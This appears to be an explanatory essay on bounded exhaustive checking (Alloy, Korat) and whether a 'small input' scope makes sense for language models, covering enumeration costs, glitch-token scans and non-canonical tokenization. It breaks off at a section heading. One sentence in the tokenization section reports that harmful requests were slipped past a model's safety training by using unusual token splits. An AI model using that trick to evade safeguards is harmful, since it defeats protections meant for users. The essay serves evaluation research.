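# What a "small" input could mean for language models and agents

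## What does a scope bound in software, and what would a language model need in its place?

Bounded exhaustive checking is a family of methods for finding errors in software. The user sets a limit on size, called the scope. A tool then checks every case within the scope, either by running each one or by using a mathematical argument that covers them all, but it checks nothing larger. In ordinary testing, the tester instead picks a modest number of cases of any size, often at random.

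This trade makes sense if errors tend to show up in small cases, and reasonable evidence suggests they do for many ordinary programs. It is harder even to ask whether the same is true of language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because "small" has no settled meaning for them. A short prompt, a two-turn conversation, an agent with a single tool and a slight rewording of a familiar question are all small in some sense, but checking every case of one kind would establish little about the others. The scope parameter is the quantity that the limit applies to. Software has a natural one, and the reasons it works show what a substitute would have to do.

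### What Alloy bounds

The best-known example is Alloy, a language for describing software designs that comes with a tool for checking the descriptions. Its creator presents the method as running all small tests (Jackson, 2019, *Alloy*). A designer declares types of object, such as network nodes and packets, states how the objects may relate to one another, and writes down a property that should hold. The designer then chooses the scope, which bounds the number of objects of each type. A scope of 5 covers every arrangement with at most five objects of each type. The bounds can also differ between types, as a user points out in *Larger scope to make sure?*, a thread on Alloy's discussion forum.

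Jackson illustrates the method with a flaw in a browser defence against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a user's browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. The defence attaches to every request a label naming where it originated, and a protected server accepts only requests that bear its own label or come straight from the user's browser. Jackson asked the tool to find, at a scope of 5, a case in which a bad server still causes a request to reach the protected one, and it found one in 30 milliseconds. The browser loads a page from the protected server, the page contains a request to the bad server, and the bad server replies with a redirect that sends the browser back to the protected server. That last request still carries the protected server's label. The failure takes three requests and two responses, as many events as the scope allowed.

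The small-scope hypothesis is the claim that most bugs have a small counterexample, meaning a small case in which the expected property fails. This is an empirical claim about the designs people actually write, since it is logically possible for a design to fail only when it has a thousand nodes.

Suppose the tool finds no counterexample at a scope of 5. Assuming the tool itself is correct, this proves that the property holds for every case within that scope, but it proves nothing about cases with six nodes. A better tool could not solve this problem in general, because the logic underlying Alloy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question a designer can write in it. Jackson (2001), in *Alloy*, an early description of the language, raised the possibility of exceptions. If one can show that a formula has a counterexample only when it has one within a particular scope,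 then finding none at that scope proves that the formula always holds. Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, sketched a theorem that gives such a scope for some formulas. For all other formulas, concluding that there are no counterexamples because there are no small ones depends on the small scope hypothesis.

A check can also pass because the scope is too small for much to happen. *Improvements to Transitive-Closure-based Model Checking in Alloy* (Farheen, 2018) covers designs that change state over time. At small scopes, Farheen found what the thesis calls spurious instances, which are fragments that may lack a starting state or any interesting operation. In a model of musical chairs, an instance with five states was still spurious, but one with eight was not. To avoid this problem, Farheen added conditions that force certain key states to appear, and treated the size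 those conditions require as the "significant scope".

### Counting the cases

The number of cases inside even a small scope can be enormous. Take one binary relation over five objects, for instance "node a can send to node b". There are 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs, and each pair is either in the relation or out of it, so the relation has 2^25 possible values, about 34 million. A design with five such relations has (2^25)^5 = 2^125 possible states, or about 10^37. As Jackson remarks of this example, checking a billion cases per second would take many times the age of the universe. (It comes to roughly 10^21 years.)

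With k objects the exponent for each relation is k × k, so the count climbs very steeply:

| Objects (k) | Values of one relation | States with five relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 3 | 512 | about 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 4 | 65,536 | about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 5 | about 34 million | about 4.3 × 10^37 |

Checking every state of the five-relation design one at a time, at a billion states per second, would take about ten hours with three objects and about 38 million years with four. Alloy users routinely go beyond a scope of 3, even though this table alone makes 3 look like the practical limit.

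### Why Alloy copes anyway

Alloy turns the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem instead of visiting the states one by one. The problem is to determine whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of those variables. A SAT solver is a program that either finds such a setting or shows that there is none.

*Automating First-Order Relational Logic* (Jackson, 2000) describes the translation. The tool first negates the property, so that any solution will be a counterexample. It then replaces each relation with a grid of bits, where the bit in row i and column j is 1 when the relation links object i to object j. Every constraint in the design becomes a formula over these bits. If the solver finds a solution, the tool translates the bits back into objects and links.

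To see the steps in a toy case, take the false claim that a relation r links every object in a set X to exactly one object in a set Y, with two objects in each set. Six bits are enough to encode a counterexample. Two of them, x0 and x1, pick out the member of X that breaks the claim, and the other four, r00, r01, r10 and r11, record the links. The chosen member is linked to the first object in Y if (x0 and r00) or (x1 and r10) is true, and to the second if (x0 and r01) or (x1 and r11) is true. The formula requires x0 and x1 to pick a single object, and requires the two link conditions to be both true or both false, so that the object has either two links or none. One solution sets r00, r01 and x1 to true and everything else to false, which means the second member of X has no link.

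A typical SAT solver avoids checking every state individually. It fixes a few bits at a time, and as soon as the bits fixed so far make the formula false, it skips every way of filling in the rest. In a 125-bit problem, a contradiction among the first ten bits rules out 2^115 states at once. SAT is still intractable in the worst case, but most instances that arise in practice are manageable.

In 2000, Jackson reported timings for a model of COM, Microsoft's system for combining software components, analysed on a slow 233 MHz computer. At a scope of 3, the model needed 132 bits, which is a larger space than the 10^37 states above, and the tool exhausted it in 37 to 218 seconds, depending on the theorem. At a scope of 4, the model needed 240 bits. The quickest theorem then took 240 seconds, and the paper gives no upper figure. The growth is steep, but the raw number of states is a poor guide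 to the scope at which it becomes a problem.

Alloy also reduces the search through symmetry breaking. The five nodes in a design differ only in how they relate to other things, so swapping the names of nodes 1 and 2 throughout gives the same case under different labels. Five objects of one type can be labelled in 5! = 120 ways, which means that up to 120 states are duplicates of a single case. Alloy adds constraints that rule out most of these duplicates. If all the objects in the 10^37 example are of one type, removing every duplicate would still leave about 10^35 states for the solver to handle.

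Some tools do run every case. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues used Korat, which generates all the legal inputs to a Java program within a scope and runs the program on each. Their running example is a method that removes an element from a binary search tree, a branching structure that keeps its elements in order. For trees of up to three nodes, there are 1,769,472 ways to fill in the objects' fields, but nearly all of them are invalid or repeat another tree under different labels. Korat prunes these during generation and keeps 15 trees. With three possible elements to remove, that makes 45 inputs. At a scope of seven, Korat took less than ten seconds to generate 41,300 inputs for the methods that add and remove elements, and less than two seconds to check them all.

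A large number of cases therefore does not by itself rule out bounded exhaustive checking. It matters more whether the cases have structure that lets a tool eliminate most of them in bulk. Alloy and Korat can exploit explicit logical constraints, a strict rule for what counts as a legal input, and objects with interchangeable names.

### How small is small enough?

Most of the direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from planting faults. Marinov and colleagues took ten data structures and made roughly 200 to 300 altered versions of each, for example by swapping one operator or variable for another. They then counted how many altered versions were exposed by the inputs within each scope. For eight of the ten structures, inputs of at most four to seven elements exposed over 90% of the altered versions. For the other two, the figures were 89% and 90%. In one of those two, all the surviving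 versions that the team inspected behaved identically to the original, so no input of any size could have exposed them.

One of the planted faults shows what determines the smallest input size that reveals a fault. In the tree-removal method, a loop walks down one side of the tree, and the fault makes each pass restart from the same place. If the loop runs once or not at all, the faulty program behaves correctly. Trees with up to four nodes together execute every line of the method but never make the loop run twice, so testing only those trees would miss the fault. With five nodes, the loop runs a second time and never stops.

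Two further results offer less direct support. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports diminishing benefits from larger scopes in experiments on programs in Whiley, a language in which programmers state what each function requires and guarantees. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) describes a method that picks test cases to tell rival specifications apart. On 28 problems with 16 candidates each, raising the scope from 3 to 7 made the method substantially slower and did not reduce the number of test cases it needed. This suggests that the useful distinctions had already appeared at scope 3, though it doesn't directly measure the scope at which bugs appear.

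These figures apply to the kinds of programs that were tested. Data structures with planted errors are a favourable case for small scopes, and software has known exceptions, such as bugs that appear only when a buffer fills up. Even within Alloy, the right number depends on what the scope limits. *Larger scope to make sure?* gives the usual advice as three to five objects per type, but the default for traces, which are sequences of states over time, is 10 steps, because interesting behaviour often needs a longer run to develop.

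### The same question for a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list, whose length is the vocabulary size, V. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each of the V possible next tokens. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The software can sample, which means picking at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most likely token, which removes that source of randomness. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

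A single forward pass has a finite number of possible inputs, just as an Alloy scope contains a finite number of cases. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n sequences of n tokens, a number that grows very quickly with n. Language models mostly lack the structure that makes Alloy's search manageable. Their tokens are not interchangeable, so swapping the tokens for "salt" and "arsenic" throughout a recipe produces a different case that needs a different answer. No strict rule reduces the number of candidates either, since a model will accept any sequence of tokens, including gibberish. The object being examined is also a very large body of arithmetic with learned numbers in it, rather than a short list of logical constraints that somebody wrote down.

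A program in Korat's experiments either handled an input correctly or did not. A language model that samples its replies may answer the same input acceptably 999 times and unacceptably the next time. Anyone setting a scope for such a model therefore has to decide whether a case is the input alone, with a requirement on the probability of a bad reply, or the input together with one particular reply.

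Models also rarely work in a single exchange. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a conversation consists of several turns. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps and reads the results. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats the length of an agent's plans and the number of agents as dimensions that affect how hard verification is. A case for an agent has to include whatever the tools return, which may be a web page that the people doing the checking didn't write.

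Finally, every check needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. In Alloy, the oracle is the stated property, and in Korat it is a set of conditions that must hold after each method has run. A model's free-form answer to a medical question may have no oracle, or only a doctor's judgement.

### Six tests for a scope parameter

The way Alloy and Korat use scopes suggests the requirements for a scope parameter listed below. They are inferred here to compare candidates and are not a standard from the literature.

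1. Every case has a size. There must be a rule that settles, for any case at all, whether it falls within the bound. The size may consist of several numbers, as in Alloy, where each type has its own. "Simple questions" fails this test, because people will disagree about which questions are simple.

2. The cases within each bound are finite in number, or some method covers them without a list. Alloy and Korat both start from finite sets. A bound that leaves an infinite set inside needs a mathematical argument that handles the whole set together.

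3. As the bound grows, it eventually reaches every case of interest. Every finite arrangement of nodes and packets lies within some Alloy scope. By contrast, suppose the cases are the ways of filling in up to k blanks in a fixed template of a prompt. However large k becomes, the check never leaves the template.

4. The cost is affordable at a bound large enough to be useful. Two sizes matter here: the largest that one can afford and the smallest at which anything worth checking can happen. For the search tree above, six nodes were enough to expose every planted fault that changed the program's behaviour, and seven cost a few seconds. Had the affordable limit been four, the exercise would have been much less valuable.

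5. An oracle can judge each case, and judge it accurately. The volume of cases makes this demanding. For one of the data structures, an array-based priority queue, a scope of seven contained 1,175,620 inputs. An oracle that erred once in a thousand would return nearly 1,200 wrong verdicts on such a set, and an investigator would have to sort the false alarms from the bugs while the missed bugs stayed hidden. An exact rule such as "the agent never calls the delete tool" avoids the difficulty. "The answer is not misleading" does not.

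6. There is some reason to expect failures at small sizes. This is the small-scope hypothesis for the new parameter, and it needs its own evidence.

A parameter that passes the first five tests but fails the last still supports a proof about the bounded set, which is enough for some purposes, but it doesn't justify confidence about anything larger. For the data structures, such confidence is plausible because the code handles the thousandth node with the same few lines that handled the second, so a wrong line usually causes a failure while the structure is still small. A trained network also reuses the same weights across its input, but it may have learned a behaviour tied to one particular long phrase, and nothing obvious guarantees that a shorter phrase would trigger it.

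The reason need not concern the size of the input, however. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) looked for bugs in GPU kernels, the small, heavily optimised programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on graphics processors. The usual test runs a kernel on random inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted reference, which misses bugs that only rare inputs reveal. In one kernel, a loop stopped a step early, so a sum left out half of its terms. A later step flattened the values that typical inputs produce, so the largest error across 400,000 sampled output positions was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01.

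Biberstein and colleagues reasoned that few inputs trigger such bugs, but a triggered bug tends to corrupt many entries of the result. Their tool, Dirigo, therefore picks a single output position and uses a relative of a SAT solver to compare the two programs at that position for all possible input values. They applied it to 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed the usual test and found 600 of them faulty. Of the 226 bugs found by the position-by-position comparison, 218 appeared at the first position tried, and the rarest took 1,289 positions to find.

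The tool bounds the number of output positions and leaves the unbounded part, the input values, to the solver. It can therefore cover an infinite set of inputs without listing them, and it has a good reason to start small that is unrelated to input length. This approach depends on conditions that kernels happen to meet, above all a trusted reference program and a sequence of operations that stays the same whatever the input values are. The tool also treats computer arithmetic as exact, so it cannot find rounding errors. A trained language model has no reference program for what it ought to say, and the kernel results don't establish whether its failures are dense along any measurable dimension, which would have to be tested empirically.

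## How many inputs are there at one, two, three and four tokens?

The most obvious scope parameter for a language model is the length of the prompt in tokens. Every prompt has a length, each length allows a finite number of prompts, and any given prompt falls within a large enough bound. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by the size of the vocabulary, which is a hundred thousand or more in modern models.

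### Counting the prompts

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n prompts of exactly n tokens. A scope of k tokens takes in every prompt of up to k tokens, so the total is

V + V^2 + ... + V^k.

Almost all of this sum comes from its last term. With V = 100,000, only about one in 100,000 prompts of up to four tokens has fewer than four. Counting prompts of up to four tokens therefore gives nearly the same number as counting prompts of exactly four.

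Vocabulary sizes differ a good deal between models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, give 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 100,260 for OpenAI's GPT-4. For a current model, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give 248,320 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The formula then yields these totals:

| Longest prompt (k) | Llama 2 (V = 32,000) | GPT-4 (V = 100,260) | Qwen3.8-27B (V = 248,320) |
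|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 100,260 | 248,320 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 6.2 × 10^10 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^90 | 1.1 × 10^100 | 7.9 × 10^107 |

Twenty tokens is roughly one English sentence. GPT-4's count passes the 10^37 states of Jackson's five-relation example at only eight tokens.

A larger vocabulary lets a model cover the same text in fewer tokens, but it also increases the number of possible inputs to check at any fixed scope. At three tokens, Qwen3.8-27B has more than 460 times as many possible prompts as Llama 2. A three-token scope therefore differs between models in both the work needed to check it and the amount of text it covers.

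The formula counts sequences of tokens, and several sequences can spell the same text. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer turns "Infrastructure" into a single token, so someone who types the word will never send the three smaller tokens that also spell it. Some vocabulary entries never come out of the tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these unreachable and reports more than 1,400 of them among the emojis in Cohere's Command R and R+ models. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can still feed it any sequence of tokens, so the full count is the right one for what the model accepts. A count restricted to text that people might write would be far smaller.

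### The cost of reading every prompt

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter, or learned number in the network, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, this gives 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is minor in prompts this short.

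Most of the work of processing a four-token prompt repeats work done for other prompts that begin with the same tokens. In a standard language model, the computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The intermediate results for "the old" are therefore the same whether the next token is "man" or "car", and software can store and reuse them.

To run a whole scope, the software processes one first token, keeps the results, and tries all V second tokens after it. After each second token it tries all V third tokens, and so on, before it moves to the next first token. Every prompt longer than one token is a shorter prompt in the scope plus one more token, so the software processes only one new token per prompt. At four tokens, this cuts the work by a factor of about four. It also needs little memory, because the software keeps only the results for the prompt it is currently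 extending.

The total computation is then the number of prompts times 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP. We can convert this into hours and money using the training of xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that this training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. The table below assumes V = 100,000 and the same amount of computation per hour and per dollar as Grok 4's training.

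| Longest prompt | Prompts | FLOP to read them all | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2.5 seconds | under a cent |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 69 hours | about $140 |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.9 million hours | about $14 million |
| 4 tokens | 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 690 billion hours | about $1.4 trillion |

Reading every prompt of up to three tokens takes about as much computation as training GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which it describes as similar to GPT-4. It marks the estimate as low-precision because it was inferred from benchmark scores, but an error of a factor of two or three in either direction would not change the comparison much.

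Running a model on every four-token input would take 2,800 times as much compute as training Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. It would take a million H100s nearly 80 years. Some developer may have done a larger training run without disclosing it, but even if that run used ten times as much compute as Grok 4's, running every four-token input would take 280 times as much.

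### Adding the replies

These figures cover only reading the prompts, which gives the model's probability for every possible first token of its reply. That is enough to check a narrow property, such as whether the model ever gives a particular token more than a 1% chance of starting its reply. But most properties people care about concern the whole reply.

Each token of a reply adds one token of computation, so a 200-token reply raises the computation per prompt from one token to 201. Reusing shared beginnings doesn't reduce this added work, because the intermediate results for a reply depend on the prompt before it. Two prompts that lead to the same reply still need separate computations.

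With replies of this length, the one-token scope needs 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or about eight minutes on one H100. The two-token scope needs 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $28,000. The three-token scope needs 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than five times the compute used to train Grok 4. The time and dollar estimates are optimistic because models generate replies one token at a time, which chips do less efficiently than processing training text.

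One reply per prompt is enough if the software always picks the most likely next token. If it samples, a prompt that produces a bad reply once in 1,000 attempts will look fine in a single run 99.9% of the time. Collecting 1,000 replies for each prompt of up to two tokens would take 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is again on the scale of training GPT-4. Even then, 1,000 good replies to a prompt would only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 0.3%.

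It is also impossible to list every reply the model might give. With V = 100,000, each prompt has 10^1000 possible replies of 200 tokens. So when a model samples its replies, a test can include every input within the scope but can only estimate how often each one goes wrong.

### Judging ten billion replies

A person or program then has to judge whether each reply is acceptable. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies, which would be an excellent rate for most questions about meaning. The two-token scope produces 10^10 replies, so the judge would raise about 10 million false alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person more than 80 years of full-time work.

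Real failures would be hard to find among the false alarms. If 10,000 of the replies were truly bad and the judge flagged every one, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. Reducing the false alarms to ten would require the judge's error rate to be one in a billion.

The available evidence on automatic judges falls well short of this. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, to decide whether replies to harmful requests were unsafe, and its verdicts agreed with people's in 93% of cases. When the task was to judge whether an answer was relevant to a named entity, agreement was 94% on a sample of 50 replies. These figures don't give the false-alarm rate, because a judge can disagree with people by being too lenient or too strict. But if one good reply in 100 set off a false alarm, there would be 100 million false alarms in the two-token scope. A sample of 50 is also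 far too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, since a judge with that rate would usually raise no false alarms in 50 good replies.

A second judge could re-examine the alarms. If its errors were independent of the first judge's and equally rare, 10 million false alarms would shrink to 10,000. However, two language models may well misjudge the same replies, and rechecking the alarms wouldn't catch bad replies that the first judge missed. As long as the judge can miss failures, a run without alarms doesn't prove that the bounded set contains no failures.

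People cannot do the whole task either. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) cites a practitioner's estimate that one person could look through a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in half a day, at ten tokens per second. At ten prompts per second, looking at every two-token prompt would take 32 years without a break.

An exact rule avoids most of this trouble. If the task is to repeat a string, a program can check whether the output matches it exactly, using almost no compute. The large scans of one-token inputs use tasks like this.

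### What scans at one token have found

These scans are meant to find glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave abnormally when they appear in its input. Li and colleagues give an example from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model gave a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome, but when the user removed a space so that the question contained "TheNitrome", the tokenizer turned the name into a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes.

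The usual explanation is that developers build the vocabulary first, often from a smaller and different body of text than they later use to train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very short units and repeatedly merges a frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A single odd document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one document that illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. If such a string hardly appears in the model's training text, training barely adjusts the numbers that represent its token, so the model learns almost nothing about it.

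Li and colleagues searched seven models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Several of the models share a vocabulary, so the total of 182,517 tokens is the sum of three vocabularies. They asked the model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and state its length. If the model failed any of these tasks, they counted the token as a glitch token. They removed the deliberate randomness from the replies and ran each experiment five times. They found 7,895 glitch tokens in total.

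This rule catches more than neglected tokens. When GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur, the refusal counted as a failure, although refusals made up only about 1% of its failures on the repetition task. Glitch tokens also accounted for more than 2% of the tokens in the datasets Li and colleagues examined, and one model's list includes "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which is so common that it almost certainly appeared in the training text. Some of the failures probably occurred only because the models were poor at spelling or counting.

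Scanning one model is also a poor way to predict another model's glitch tokens. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 use the same vocabulary, but they had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap that Li and colleagues put at 34%. The overlap was 65% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

In their timing experiment, a full pass over one model's vocabulary took about four to eleven hours, though elsewhere they write that it typically takes over a week. To save time, they built GlitchHunter, which groups tokens with similar internal representations and tests 5% of each group. It keeps the groups where it finds glitch tokens and repeats the process on them. This cut the average time from about six hours to under an hour and a half, but the tool found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. That may be acceptable for a quick search, but it loses the main benefit of testing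 every member of a bounded set.

Land and Bartolo built their filter around the suspected cause, a token's absence from training. In many models, the numbers that represent such a token as input stay small or shrink towards zero, so a small overall magnitude is a warning sign. For models that use the same numbers for input and output, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's numbers resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would lead the model to repeat a normal token with high probability. They confirmed a candidate only if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

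The confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Their number ranged from 6 in AI21's Jamba to 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B. Models that borrowed a large vocabulary and then trained on different text tended to have the most, which fits the mismatch explanation.

Land and Bartolo also compared their filter with full enumeration. In OLMo, an open research model, they ran the repetition test on 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191 problem tokens. Testing only the filter's top 2% had confirmed 175 of these, or about 92%, but only the full run showed that the filter had missed 16. The filter requires access to the model's weights, so for closed models they relied on other clues, such as tokens that had failed in open models with the same vocabulary. Their threshold is also strict, and they acknowledge that tokens that pass the repetition test can still cause incorrect behaviour.

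Miyashita's method examines the model's final layer without running the model. That layer converts the network's internal result into scores for the possible next tokens, and the method flags tokens that play an unusually small part in the layer's dominant patterns. In GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has released, the flagged entries included blank reserved slots, Chinese gambling spam and one token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew as a glitch. The flagged entries are only candidates, because the cut-off is a rule of thumb that Miyashita has not yet tested against a labelled set.

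In the newest scan, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open-weight models, about 1.8 million model-token pairs. They used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, always took the most likely next token, and cut off replies at 64 tokens. They also turned off reasoning before answering in the Qwen models, so the results don't show how those models perform with it on. The proportion of glitch tokens ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B, an older model.

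The four studies differ in how they define a problem token, and the proportions vary accordingly:

| Scan | How it decides | Tokens flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, seven models | fails to repeat, spell or count | 7,895 of 182,517 (4.3%) |
| Land and Bartolo, OLMo | under 1% probability of repeating | 191 of 49,575 (0.4%) |
| Miyashita, GPT-OSS-120B | low score from the weights alone | 9,819 of 201,088 (4.9%) |
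| Tang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | fails to repeat, spell or count | 29,451 of 248,320 (11.9%) |
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | fails to repeat | 16,884 of 248,320 (6.8%) |

The last two rows come from the same run. Dropping the spelling and length tasks reduces the number of glitch tokens by over 40% without any change to the model.

None of the scans that run a model covers the set of prompts that are exactly one token long, either. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a string has several tokens, and only one slot varies. Such a scan accounts for every token in that slot under that wording, but not for the same tokens under a different instruction or for two unusual tokens side by side.

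Failures found this way carry over to some longer inputs. Tang and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three fuller tasks: answering a question about a named entity, copying a whole sentence, and completing a piece of code. The model failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. The effect on ordinary benchmark questions was much smaller. Replacing glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same string changed the outcome in only 7 of 489 affected cases.

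Indirect evidence from *GlitchPatch* suggests that some failures first appear at two tokens, where a one-token scan cannot find them. Its repair method searches for a replacement sequence of tokens that individually passed all three tasks. On Qwen3.8-27B, it repaired 87.5% of glitch tokens when the search accounted for how adjacent pairs behaved, and 81.7% when it ignored the pairs. Tang and colleagues tested only the pairs that came up in their search, not all 62 billion in that vocabulary.

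### Where enumeration stops

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, running every prompt of up to two tokens is practical if one fixed reply per prompt is enough and an exact rule can judge it. If the model samples its replies, or if judging them requires understanding their meaning, the practical limit is one token. At three tokens, a wealthy developer could afford to have the model process every prompt, but not to have it generate replies.

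The limits are tighter for current models. If Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, as its name suggests, generating a 200-token reply to every two-token prompt would cost about $650,000 at Grok 4's rates. Processing every three-token prompt, without generating any replies, would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than it took to train Grok 4. Enumerating longer inputs is feasible only for toy models with tiny vocabularies, such as the Max-of-K transformer, which picks the largest of a few numbers.

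Faster hardware and larger budgets will raise these limits slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If the compute available for checking grew at the same pace, it would take about seven years to increase by the factor of 100,000 needed to check inputs one token longer.

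## Is a short input a small one?

Enumeration is feasible only up to about two tokens, and token length is an imperfect measure of how small an input is, even though it looks like the natural counterpart to the number of objects in an Alloy scope. One text can have several token lengths, tokens lack the properties that make Alloy's objects easy to handle, and some very long inputs are simpler than some very short ones.

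### One text, several token lengths

Researchers call the tokenizer's own split of a text the canonical tokenization, but the same vocabulary usually allows other splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "cat" with a space in front, which can be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at", among other splits.

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so it cuts 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", and cutting after every digit gives seven tokens. If the vocabulary contains every group of one, two or three digits, this number can be split in 44 ways, into three to seven tokens.

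A simple argument gives an upper bound for any text. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap either holds a cut or does not, so there are at most 2^(n−1) splits. For the seven digits the bound is 64, and the 20 splits that drop out all need a group of four or more digits. For a 100-character message the bound is about 6 × 10^29. (Many tokenizers can also cut inside a character that takes up several bytes, such as an emoji. For such text, n has to count bytes.)

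If models treated all splits of a text alike, a tester could check the canonical one and ignore the rest. Zheng and colleagues tried this with three models on 20 benchmarks. They replaced the canonical tokens with a random finer split, or with single characters, and measured how much of its original performance each model kept:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
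| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some drops were much larger than the averages. On one set of science questions, random splits cut OLMo-2's accuracy from 77% to under 40%. Models not yet trained to follow instructions did far worse, and replied to character-by-character prompts with garbled text.

Those tests were mainly in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits hurt Llama-3.1-8B most, lowering its performance by 23.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi also cite Geh and colleagues, who got harmful requests past a model's safety training by choosing unusual splits without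 changing the text.

Zheng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B add and subtract ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits in threes from the right instead of from the left raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, although each number takes four tokens either way.

A scope in tokens therefore has to state which splits it includes. If users can send only text, the canonical split is enough, and each text has one length for a given tokenizer. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical split is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the whole text's probability. If an attacker can feed tokens to the model directly, each split of a text is a separate input. A result for that scope also stops applying if a developer later prunes or replaces the vocabulary, because the same text then reaches the network as different tokens.

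### Characters, bytes and words

A text has the same number of characters and bytes whichever model processes it. For this reason, *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured length in characters when comparing four models. The average number of characters per token ranged from 3.6 for old poetry under one tokenizer to 4.8 for web pages under another, so twenty tokens of English are about 72 to 96 characters.

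The same number of tokens can hold far less text in another language. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen's tokenizer splits text in Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and six other languages almost into single characters. Twenty tokens of Tamil may be little more than twenty characters, so a clean result at that length would cover inputs of only a few words.

The choice of unit also changes how far a fixed budget reaches. The table below assumes that a tester can afford about 10 billion prompts:

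| Unit | Possible values | Largest complete scope | English text at that scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 256 | 4 | 4 characters |
| Common characters | 93 | 5 | 5 characters |
| Letters and the space | 27 | 7 | 7 characters |
| Tokens | 100,000 | 2 | about 9 characters on average |

A scope measured in tokens can include the longest strings, because many common strings are single tokens, but its coverage is uneven. A two-token scope includes some strings of more than twenty characters and leaves out some of only three. A five-character scope includes every string of that length in its alphabet, so the result is easier to interpret. The network still reads tokens, however, so the tokenizer has to count as part of the system being tested.

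Words are a worse unit than either, because a limit of three words still allows infinitely many inputs. A typing error or an invented name counts as a new word, and a word can be any length. A fixed dictionary would make the set finite, but then a message with a misspelling would have no size.

### Tokens are not interchangeable

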